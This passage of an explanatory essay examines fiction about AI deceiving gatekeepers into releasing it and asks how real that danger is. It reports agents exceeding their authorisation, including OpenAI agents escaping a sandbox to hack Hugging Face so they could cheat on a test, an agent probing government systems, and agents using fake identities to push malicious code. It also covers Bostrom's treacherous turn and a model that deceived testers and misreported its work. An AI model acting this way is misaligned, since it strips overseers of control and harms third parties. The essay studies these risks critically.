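Running time explains some of the omissions. Noessel's top-ranked title, *Person of Interest*, ran for five years on television and had time to show in flashback how its AI was built. Shorter stories can include such history too. In *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction, Fact, and Our Dreams for the Future* (2020), a discussion among science-fiction writers, Malka Older asks for more fiction in which AI has a complicated history of "trends and missteps". Martha Wells recalls a half-hour episode of the sitcom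 *Better Off Ted* in which the AI neither plots nor lies. A company trains it to recognise only the white employees and then installs it to run the lifts, so nobody else can get around the building.

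## Whether the plot describes a real danger

These stories are invented, so they can't show whether a real AI could deceive people into releasing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, calls forgetting this *generalising from fictional evidence*. He first used the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to the LessWrong entry *Generalization from fictional evidence*. He explained it at length in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

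Yudkowsky describes people who don't think *The Terminator* is a prophecy. But when he asks them to suppose that somebody builds a very smart AI, they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in the film, as if the war had really happened on another planet. He once did much the same. In a discussion that touched on brain–computer interfaces, someone cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel, and Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware before remembering that the character wasn't real.

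Stories also describe the future in far more detail than anyone could know. A novelist has to pick one outcome and describe it, while a forecaster can spread her probability over many outcomes or admit ignorance. Yudkowsky measures the evidence needed to justify such detail in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities left. He treats the world of *The Matrix* as a "100-bit proposition", roughly one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰. Cutting those to four would take 98 bits of evidence, and only then would this future deserve its own discussion. Somebody who starts by asking whether AIs will keep people in capsules is considering that future without nearly all of the evidence needed to single it out.

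People also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a claim because it sounds like a film. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, complains that critics of AI risk often attack film plots and even attribute them to researchers who have rejected them. The quality of a film about a danger doesn't affect how likely the danger is. A writer's considered forecast might be some evidence, but a plot is a poor guide to what its writer expects. *Terminator 3*'s writers, for example, probably needed a way for their heroes to lose.

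### The argument without the story

Without its characters, the plot implies an argument with four premises:

1. An AI may have aims that its release would serve.
2. It can hide those aims from the people who restrain it.
3. It can mislead a gatekeeper into releasing it.
4. People cannot undo the release.

If all four are true of some AI, locking it up is much less safe than it looks, because keeping it confined depends on the gatekeeper having accurate information.

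*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) surveys objections to worrying about AI. One is that arguments like this one depend on a string of conditions and collapse if any of them fails. The paper answers that AI already does harm and that even a benign system is dangerous in the wrong hands. Both points may be true, but they don't support this argument, which is about one particular route to harm.

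The complaint's arithmetic is correct. The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first premise, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Four premises at 90% each give about 66%, and four at 50% about 6%. But the premises aren't independent. An AI clever enough to hide its aims is probably also good at misleading people, so anyone who accepts the second premise should give the third a higher probability than they otherwise would. The result also depends heavily on which AI one has in mind, and the evidence from 2026 is about systems well short of superintelligence.

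### Aims that release would serve

Human beings resent captivity because evolution gave them bodies to protect and lives to lead. Software has no such history, so a story has to explain why a machine would want to get out. Film-makers usually give the machine a human motive, such as hatred or fear of death.

Eden argues that an AI could be dangerous without being hostile. Nearly all the serious accounts he reviews describe a danger from indifference, in which an AI pursues a goal to which human welfare is irrelevant, and they reject the idea that it would spontaneously turn malevolent. Release can help with almost any goal of this kind, because a free system can reach more computers and information and is harder to switch off. Eden cites theorists who think self-preservation could emerge in an advanced AI without anyone programming it, though he notes that one well-known version of the argument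 rests on several assumptions.

An indifferent AI doesn't have to be conscious, either. Ava leaves Caleb locked in whether or not she has feelings.

In July 2026, *agents* from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave a real example of why an AI might try to escape. (An agent is an AI program that carries out a series of actions with little human supervision.) OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in an isolated environment, or *sandbox*. The agents broke out of it and into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data, to look for secret information that would let them cheat on the test. In WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), OpenAI says they went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

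Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects in the same report to calling this an AI gone rogue. He points out that people chose to switch off safeguards and that the system followed its instructions, which asked for complex attacks. He is right that the company bears responsibility, but the first premise doesn't require the aim to be the AI's own. OpenAI supplied the aim, and the agents found without human direction that leaving the sandbox would serve it. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, called this the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model used for hacking.

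A more hopeful objection is that developers can train their models to respect limits. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, OpenAI describes the model as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. If so, the first premise is less true of Astra than of Sol. But such progress can reverse. OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope.

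### The treacherous turn

The best-known account of how an AI might hide its aims is in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (Bostrom, 2014), an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*. He imagines a future in which automated cars and weapons sometimes kill people by mistake. As engineers make them smarter, the accidents become rarer, and everyone reasonably concludes that smarter AI is safer. Meanwhile, some researchers carefully test a more general AI in a sandbox while gradually raising its intelligence. It behaves better and better, so they let it out, with disastrous results.

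Bostrom argues that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". An AI that is too weak to get its way against human opposition does best by cooperating. Once it is strong enough to win, it no longer gains anything by cooperating and makes the treacherous turn, in which it starts to arrange the world according to its own goals.

The obvious plan is for the AI to behave well so that people will let it grow, but Bostrom warns against assuming that this is the only one. An AI might not care about its own survival if it expected its makers to replace it with a similar system with similar goals. It could then malfunction on purpose in some reassuring way. The engineers would take it apart, think they had learned something important, and trust the next system more.

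In another version, the AI has nothing to hide for most of its existence. Its makers might, for example, give it the goal of making the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant, so it does. Later it becomes clever enough to realise that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. If people could still stop it, it might hide this idea until they no longer could. Its earlier good behaviour was sincere, but it misled everyone about what the AI would do later.

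*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, gives a similarly undramatic reason for the early cooperation. An agent that can't take what it wants by force may do best by trading with others, which makes it appear to care about their interests. If it later finds an easier way to get the same things, it may turn on them without holding any grudge.

Skynet attacks soon after it becomes self-aware, and in *Terminator 2* it is defending itself against people who want to switch it off. Bostrom's AI turns on people once it is capable enough, without any such awakening or provocation. His gatekeepers test the AI carefully and release it because it passes, whereas Brewster is rushed and Caleb is manipulated through his loneliness. *The Invisible Boy* is the closest of the films to Bostrom's account, since its computer also earns trust through years of good answers,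 but it is a villain with a plan to rule the earth.

### Whether tests would expose a hidden aim

Bostrom's scenario can seem to make safety impossible to demonstrate, because even an AI that behaves well in tests may be hiding that it is dangerous. A sceptic could fairly object that no test result would ever satisfy someone who reasons this way.

Passing tests is evidence that an AI is safe, but only up to a limit. Suppose that before any tests there is a 70% chance that an AI is safe, a 20% chance that it is unsafe and will fail, and a 10% chance that it is unsafe but imitates a safe AI perfectly. If it passes, testers can rule out the second possibility, and the chance that it is safe rises to 70/80, or 87.5%. A hundred more tests of the same kind would leave the figure at 87.5%, because a safe AI and a perfect imitator would both pass every one. To become more confident that the AI is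 safe, testers need evidence that can distinguish the two, which they might get by examining its internal workings or observing it in a situation that it doesn't recognise as a test.

Situations of that kind may be hard to arrange. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that models can recognise when they are being tested. This falls well short of a treacherous turn, since a model could recognise a test and behave no differently. But it gives testers a reason to doubt that good behaviour in a test will continue outside it.

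Testers have one advantage over gatekeepers in fiction, because many current models write out their reasoning before they act and their developers can read it. If Caleb could have read Ava's reasoning, he would probably have learned whether she meant to leave with him. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* cautions that written reasoning may not fully show what a model is doing, and discusses how people have become less able to monitor Astra this way.

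The agents that attacked Hugging Face hardly tried to be discreet. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* describes messages full of capital letters, exclamation marks and the occasional swear word. When the agents obtained login details for Hugging Face, one wrote "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH!" OpenAI still took about a week to realise that its own system was responsible, and later admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". The second premise may therefore be stronger than necessary, since an AI doesn't have to hide its actions if nobody is looking for them.

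### Misleading a gatekeeper

Many people find it hard to imagine that a machine could persuade them to release it when they can always say no. Yudkowsky has played a confined AI in five typed role-plays. According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, he persuaded the human gatekeeper to release him in three of them, though he calls such results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence about persuasion. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated how far they agreed with a position on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then had a typed conversation, usually of about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told participants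 whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The researchers tried hard to give the humans a chance. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations.

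| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21p over the control group, compared with about 7p for talking to a canvasser.

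The most worrying result for a gatekeeper comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and that participants were bad at noticing them. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were wrong (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The AIs in the experiment weren't trying to deceive anyone about themselves, but participants would have had trouble catching them if they had been.

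Even so, agreeing a little more with a policy is very different from unlocking a dangerous machine. The participants had little at stake and no duty to resist. A gatekeeper would know he was talking to an AI and would have been warned about it, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This fading would help an organisation that waited before acting on a decision and then reviewed it, but not Brewster, who needed only a moment to connect Skynet.

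A gatekeeper may be able to remove most of an AI's advantage over a skilled human by limiting how much and how fast it can write. In the experiments, the AIs wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An AI limited in this way could still persuade the gatekeeper, as a skilled human could.

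Organisations can also require several people to approve a release. This makes the third premise harder to satisfy if those people have separate sources of information, but adding approvers provides little extra protection when they all read the same misleading test report.

### Whether people can undo a release

Most AI companies run their models on their own computers and can switch them off. Skynet's spread over millions of machines is fictional, and the first three premises don't imply it. People might also learn from small disasters before they face a large one. The AI researcher Rohin Shah makes this argument in an interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote. He predicts that AI systems will probably have lesser failures before any that could cause extinction.

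They reply that nobody knows how quickly AI will advance or how a future system might fail, so it would be unwise to count on a mild warning. Bostrom's story adds a more specific worry, because the people in it learn from small accidents to trust smarter machines.

In the Hugging Face case, people did contain the damage. Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that the intrusion began on July 11 and ended on July 13. This is evidence against the fourth premise for present systems. It also shows how much containment depends on somebody noticing, since OpenAI and Hugging Face didn't discuss the attack with each other until around July 20. A more capable system might have used that week to make itself harder to remove, though nothing suggests that these agents did.

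Some developers already publish models that anyone can download and run, and they can't recall the copies if they later discover a dangerous flaw. Unlike in the stories, nobody has to deceive the developer into releasing the model. OpenAI expects that open-source models will soon be about as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

### Whether anyone was talked into a release in 2026

Reuters noted that the Hugging Face incident resembled science fiction. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, according to figures ITPro cites from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Some 700 of them took part in the attack. Reuters' sources also describe earlier notes about how to get free of OpenAI's controls, apparently left by one agent for later ones. Reuters couldn't establish whether these notes were connected to the escape.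 OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but didn't specify them.

These agents found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems and used them to escape. As with Proteus in *Demon Seed*, nobody agreed to let them out. OpenAI's staff had relaxed the models' safeguards because they wrongly believed the sandbox was secure, but the accounts don't suggest that the agents gave them that idea. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) looks for causes in the company's own training and testing, including difficult tasks that offered the agents no safe way to stop.

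ITPro notes that Anthropic and Meta made similar admissions about their own systems after the attack. In those cases, badly configured tests let the models reach real companies. The restrictions that the testers thought they had set up were partly missing, so no one had to be deceived into releasing the models.

UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* describes a case in Australia in which an OpenAI agent, assigned to research government health spending, ran into obstacles. On June 18 it entered a government statistics site and then three more government systems. The statistics site held only aggregate figures and was separate from the system holding individual patients' claims. The Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell them. Here too, the agent bypassed the people in charge without persuading them of anything.

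The closest real parallel to the plot comes from trials by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions that the researchers hadn't authorised. In the most serious cases, an agent tried to add malicious code to publicly developed software, and used invented identities to try to persuade one of the software's maintainers to accept the changes.

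The agent tried to make a real person believe something false and act on it. But that person, the maintainer, was guarding a piece of software and had no control over the agent's confinement. The android in "Headhunter" is a fair comparison because it also uses a false identity to get in somewhere new. AISI also found that some of the tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as set, so the agents had more reason than usual to look for a way around the rules.

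None of these accounts describes a person who freed an AI because it had deceived them. The incidents support the first premise quite strongly, because agents repeatedly went beyond their limits to finish a task. They support the third a little, because one agent tried to fool a stranger. The films focus on the gatekeeper's decision, but in 2026 the weak point was usually a faulty barrier or a slow response.

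### A release that OpenAI called off

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that in September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra the following month, after the model tried to deceive the company's researchers in internal tests. The model had also reportedly failed to follow instructions and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

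OpenAI's own explanation is milder. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI says the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users about the work it had done. A false report of finished work might be a lie, a mistake or a careless summary, and the public accounts don't give enough detail to tell which.

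Either way, the third premise failed in this case. The people responsible saw warning signs in the model's behaviour and acted on them, even though they had a product to sell. This is encouraging, but it is evidence only about deception that testers can detect. If another model had deceived them successfully, it would have gone on sale and the deception would have gone unreported.

The refusal applied only to that version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, in November 2026. Bloomberg reports that between the refusal and the release, the company paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI says that documents and spreadsheets made by GPT-6.2 follow users' directions more closely, but this doesn't show whether the model stays out of systems it has no permission to enter.

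### Release as a business decision

GPT-6.1 Astra made headlines because companies rarely hold back a finished model. In the films, an AI starts out locked up and releasing it is an extraordinary step, whereas commercial developers build their systems in order to release them. In September 2026 alone, by Gangwar's account, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna. It released GPT-6.2 days before the stock-market debut of its rival Anthropic, and advertised that the new model had beaten Anthropic's best on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

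Bostrom anticipated this pressure. In his story, anyone who objected to releasing the AI would face large industries with money at stake, scientists who had spent their careers on the project, and a general feeling that too much had gone into it to stop. The gatekeepers want to release the AI, so it only has to avoid giving them a strong reason to refuse, and doesn't need to invent a virus or fall in love with anyone.

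This makes the third premise easier to satisfy than it appears in the films, and deception less necessary. A company could release a system with harmful aims because its tests were too short, or because a competitor was about to launch something similar, without the system misleading anyone. Of the films, only *Terminator Genisys* comes close to this, and even there the company doesn't know what it is selling. A real company may know about some of a model's faults, publish a list of them, and release the model anyway because it judges that the benefits are worth the risk.

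## Whether such stories change what the public fears

Stories of deceptive release could matter even if no AI ever attempts one, because they might change what people fear and what they ask governments to do. Ed Finn made a broader version of this complaint in the *New York Times*, where he called the habit of thinking about AI through killer-robot stories dangerous. Complaints like his can involve three different claims:

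- Stories make people more afraid of AI than they would otherwise be.
- Stories give people words and images for fears they already have.
- Stories limit which futures people can imagine.

Any one of these could be true without the others. Someone who answers "Terminator" when asked about the future of AI may be no more worried than someone who has never heard of the film.

### Killer robots in a survey experiment

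Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, tested whether science fiction affects opinions about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse the campaigners of using popular culture to scare the public. Young and Carpenter published their results in 2018 and summarised them on Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research.

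Researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and varied the wording and order of the questions. Some people were asked about "killer robots", while others were asked about the same weapons in more neutral language. Half the sample first said which science-fiction films and series they had seen and then gave their opinion of the weapons. The other half did the reverse. If a reminder of robots on screen frightens people, those who answered the film questions first should have opposed the weapons more strongly.

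Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter reported the same result for the wording in an earlier post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics. In the survey described there, 500 people read phrases such as "lethal robots" and 500 read dry military language, and their answers hardly differed. A majority opposed the weapons under either description, and nearly 40% of all respondents were "strongly opposed". The two accounts may draw on the same data, so the earlier post may not be independent confirmation.

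With 500 people in each group, a survey like this can easily miss a difference smaller than about six percentage points. The phrase "killer robots" might also have frightened some people and amused others, leaving overall opposition unchanged. One reader of Carpenter's post worried that the phrase would make a serious issue sound like a comic book.

A bigger limitation is that participants read a phrase or a list of titles instead of watching a film, and most had presumably seen killer robots on screen years before. The experiment is good evidence that reminding Americans of these films has little effect on their opinions. It can't show how the films had already shaped those opinions, because that would require a comparison with people who grew up without them.

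Young and Carpenter found that the heaviest science-fiction viewers opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't decide who watched a lot of science fiction. The films may have made these viewers warier, but people who already worry about machines may also seek out films about them. An interest in technology could also lead someone to watch more science fiction and learn more about the weapons.

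Heavy viewers' opposition was even stronger when they answered the film questions first. Because the researchers controlled the order of the questions, this is better evidence of cause and effect. It suggests that reminding fans of the films brings certain worries to mind. But the result comes from a small part of the sample, where chance differences are more likely, and it concerns the effect of a reminder rather than of years of viewing.

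Young and Carpenter conclude that most opposition to killer robots comes from legitimate fears about the weapons themselves. When respondents explained their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, which describes Carpenter's survey findings, opposition was most concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military, who have better sources of information about weapons than films. Still, people don't always know where their opinions come from, so the small number of mentions is only weak evidence that science fiction had no influence.

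### Surveys of science-fiction viewers

A survey about AI in general found no overall link between watching science fiction and opposing the technology. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues questioned 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it.

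How often people watched science fiction didn't significantly predict their support in the first survey or the change in their support by the second. Brewer and colleagues suggest that friendly machines on screen, such as Data in *Star Trek*, may offset menacing ones such as Skynet.

Simple percentages gave a different impression. Brewer told the University of Delaware that science-fiction fans were "particularly favorable" towards developing AI, apparently based on the first round of the same survey. Support was 55% among people who didn't watch science fiction and higher among avid viewers. But men and people with more education also tended to support AI, and if these groups watch more science fiction, fans would be more supportive even if the films had no effect on them. The link was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for such differences. The heavy viewers in Young and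 Carpenter's survey leaned towards opposing AI that chooses whom to kill, but a person can hold that view and still support developing AI.

Brewer and colleagues did find that science fiction was linked to opinion when combined with other habits. The table shows the level of support their statistical model predicts for the second survey.

| | Doesn't watch science fiction | Watches it regularly |
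|---|---|---|
| Never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about it regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Fans who followed technology news were unusually supportive of AI, and fans who often talked about technology were unusually opposed to it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly positive news coverage made the menacing films seem exaggerated, while people in conversation tended to dwell on the frightening films because they are more dramatic. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't record what anybody read or said. Adding the combinations of fandom with news use and with conversation also raised the share of variation in support that the model explained only from 48.5% to 49.3%.

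People may rely more on films when they know little about the real technology. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) used focus groups and an online survey to examine what Americans knew about AI and whether entertainment had shaped their picture of it, and found that public knowledge was patchy. A viewer who doesn't know how AI works has less to check a film against, though this alone doesn't show that viewers believe what they see. Separating the influence of films from that of existing beliefs is also difficult in a survey, since someone who already expects AI to behave like Skynet may find *The Terminator* more realistic.

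### Experiments with stories

Experiments on dystopian fiction show that stories can change people's attitudes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018, *Perspectives on Politics*) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The researchers found no evidence for the common belief that such stories reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they can influence it.

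These experiments were about dystopian fiction in general, so they provide little evidence about fear of machines. They do suggest that surveys about fear could miss an effect, because a story might change what someone thinks is a justified response without changing how worried they are. The results don't show whether a film about a rogue AI would, for example, make viewers more willing to excuse an attack on a data centre.

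A gentle film about a robot had a different kind of effect. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two science-fiction films. In *Robot and Frank* (2012), an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the humanoid robot that looks after him. The comparison film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about journalists who interview a man building a time machine and does not involve robots. Afterwards the students answered questions about robots that care for elderly people.

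People who had watched *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of such robots, by 1.00 point on a five-point scale. Two weeks later, the difference was still 0.97 points. But one of the questions asked whether they could name chores that a robot could do for an elderly person, and the film shows a robot doing chores, so some of the extra clarity may be memory of the film.

The film didn't make students significantly more willing to use a robot. The estimated gain was 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about half a point, so the true effect could have been a modest rise, a modest fall or no change.

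Appel and colleagues did find an indirect route from the film to willingness:

1. Watching *Robot and Frank* raised clarity by 1.00 point.
2. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more agreement that robots fitted the student's own principles and self-image.
3. Each extra point of that agreement went with 0.79 points more willingness to use a robot.

Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.30 points, which is more than the total effect of 0.16, so the rest of the film's estimated influence must have been slightly negative. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a technology can also put people off it. With only 56 students, the difference could easily be chance. The experiment also randomised only the choice of film, so the later steps are correlations. Students who already liked robots may have found them easier to picture.

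Appel and colleagues warn that a film about dangerous technology and human arrogance might have produced more negative results, and that description fits most films in which an AI deceives people into releasing it. Their experiment still shows that science fiction can do more than frighten people, since a sympathetic robot made a strange technology more familiar without causing any measurable alarm.

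Research on how people learn from fiction may explain why effects on opinion are so hard to find. People who read a story often use facts from it, including wrong ones, when they later answer questions about the real world, but they do this less when the story takes place in a fantastic setting. Audiences may therefore not apply some of what they learn from *Terminator 3*, which involves time travel, to the real world.

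### Film titles as shorthand

The evidence that stories give people a way to talk about AI is better than the evidence that they make people afraid of it. When Brewer and colleagues asked people for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 11% mentioned science fiction, most often the *Terminator* films or Skynet (35 mentions), followed by *I, Robot* (15). People who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to describe AI as out of control or catastrophic.

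People who mentioned a fictional AI were no less supportive of AI than anyone else, but those who described AI as a catastrophe or a technology out of control were about a quarter of a point less supportive than others on the scale from 0 to 4. Many answers were only a word or two long, so some people whose first thought was "Terminator" may have meant it as a warning and others as a joke.

An earlier experiment by Bingaman and others, which Brewer and colleagues describe, tested how such images combine with arguments. Participants saw either menacing fictional AIs, including Skynet and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film, or friendly helper robots. They also read about AI either as a source of progress or as a danger. Support for AI was lowest among those who saw the menacing images and read the warning, and highest among those who saw the friendly robots and read about progress. This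 suggests that menacing images have more effect when they accompany an argument that AI is dangerous.

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) is the fullest study of how people use these stories. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, half between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. None of the students was taking a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, or worked in computing. Only 15 said they liked science fiction.

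Interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad long-term future involving AI and robots, and then a very good one, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students expected to happen. The separate question matters because someone can describe a robot war in detail without expecting one, and researchers who asked only for people's thoughts about the future could mistake the description for a prediction.

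When asked about a bad future, many students thought first of *Terminator*. Others mentioned *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*. About a third, including one who answered only "Like the Matrix!", used a title as shorthand and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest.

Some students used films this way without having seen them. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Another had no interest in science fiction and knew about machine takeovers from other people and from jokes on the internet. Of the 60 students, 50 mentioned science fiction without a prompt. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of them had brought it up themselves. This suggests that people are poor judges of how much they draw on fiction, which is a problem for any survey that asks them, although referring to a film doesn't prove that it has changed someone's views.

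Few students took the films as forecasts. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic, while most thought it exaggerated something true. The students tended to think the worst outcomes were 100 to 200 years away and unlikely even then. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so one-sided. If this reaction is common, frightening films could make some viewers less afraid of AI.

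One student noticed that in films, an emotional bond between a person and a robot often causes trouble later, but couldn't imagine feeling such a bond. Caleb in *Ex Machina* also begins by suspecting that Ava's charm is a distraction. People can evidently know the story and still think it could happen only to someone else.

### The imagination gap

The students found good futures much harder to describe. They hoped AI would cure diseases, improve schools or take over dangerous work, but most said so briefly and in general terms. The most common theme was an easier life. One student imagined robots doing the dishes, cooking and cleaning, and another imagined more technology like robot vacuum cleaners and smart homes.

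People describe bad AI futures vividly and good ones vaguely, a difference Vicsek and Pinter call the *imagination gap*. In the bad futures, society collapsed or machines ruled it, while in the good ones life went on much as it does now, but with less housework. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some said the good one was easier, but at least one of them seemed to mean that it was more likely and more comfortable to think about.

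Vicsek and Pinter argue that the students wanted a good future but lacked models for one. Science fiction had given them plots and characters for imagining disaster, but they came up with very few positive examples, among them *Star Wars* and *Her*. One student explained that films show more bad futures because a world where everyone is happy offers less drama. A few students wanted more stories about futures worth working towards.

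This explanation is reasonable, but the interviews can't establish it. People may find disaster easier to describe than happiness on any subject, whatever films they have seen, because a disaster such as a war is a sequence of events, while something good such as working healthcare is mostly an absence of trouble. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the same questions about a technology that seldom appears in films. If people described its bad futures just as vividly and its good futures just as vaguely, science fiction would probably not be the main cause. Researchers could also give some people a detailed story about a good AI future and test whether those readers later described such futures better than people who had read something else.

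The sample was small and unrepresentative, as Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge, and older people or engineers might answer differently. The researchers think the pattern may extend further because Hungarian popular culture draws heavily on Hollywood, and none of the students mentioned a Hungarian work of science fiction.

They also worry about the political effects. People who can picture only disaster or a better vacuum cleaner may find it hard to argue about what they want from AI. They may also put off acting on a danger they place a century away, or dismiss a real warning because it sounds like a film, a mistake Eden also found among critics of AI risk. These effects are plausible, but the interviews didn't measure political behaviour.

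Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* shared Walton's worry that dramatic stories distract people from AI's present problems. One said that books by writers such as Bostrom contain wonderful stories that make certain disasters very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make those disasters the greatest risk. Vicsek and Pinter want ambitious accounts of a good society, detailed enough for people to disagree about, rather than more realism.

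They recommend *backcasting*, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to find steps that could lead there. They also mention contests run by the Future of Life Institute for stories about a plausible good world in 2045. A scenario read only by its writers and a few specialists can hardly compete with *The Terminator*, so neither approach will close the gap by itself.

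### Before and after ChatGPT

Using real AI seems to have weakened the influence of films on the students' thinking. Many students interviewed in 2021 and 2022 had no direct experience of advanced AI. Some had used Siri, Apple's assistant, but didn't regard it as real AI. Science fiction was often their main source of ideas about the future.

By the second round, many students had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about false information, lost jobs and unfair decisions by machines. Students in the first round often assumed that AI wouldn't match human artists for the foreseeable future, if ever, while some in the second round worried that it was already moving into creative work.

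Familiarity with ChatGPT reassured some students, who thought it showed how exaggerated the films were, but others took its fluent conversation as a sign that the films might be partly right. Personal experience had made students less dependent on films but hadn't fully replaced them, because many still found it hard to imagine the future in detail.

ChatGPT may not explain the whole change, because the two rounds involved different students and a lot else happened in the three years between them. But Brewer and colleagues' survey found a similar pattern. Even in 2020, people who followed technology news were less likely to mention science fiction when they thought about AI. Both results suggest that films matter most when people have few other sources of information about AI.

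Experience could also revive the fears shown in the films. The last interviews took place in February 2025, well over a year before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. A student who had expected rogue machines in 200 years might expect them sooner after reading about the attack.

### Testing deceptive release itself

These studies all deal with robots, AI or dystopias in general. None tests a story in which an AI deceives people into releasing it, although other studies may have done so. The closest is the experiment with images of Skynet, but the images don't show how Skynet got control of the missiles.

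The shorthand is just as vague. Somebody who says "Terminator" could mean a killer robot, a nuclear war or a machine that refuses to be switched off. Only the third film has the virus trick. The bad futures that Vicsek and Pinter describe include uprisings, machine dictatorships and people becoming useless, but not a machine that tricks someone into freeing it. As the films become catchphrases, people seem to remember the uprising but forget how it started.

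A direct test would need two versions of the same story. One group could watch *Terminator 3* as it is, with General Brewster connecting Skynet to stop the virus. A second could watch a re-edited version in which he connects it on schedule, with no virus and no deception. A third could watch a film without AI. Both versions would end in nuclear war, so a difference between the first two groups would come from the deception rather than the bleak ending.

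The researchers would also have to ask about attitudes other than fear. The plot's distinctive lesson is that a gatekeeper can make a terrible decision for reasons that seem good. Viewers who absorbed this lesson might put less trust in an AI that had behaved well in tests, or object to letting a single official approve a release, without becoming more afraid of AI in general.

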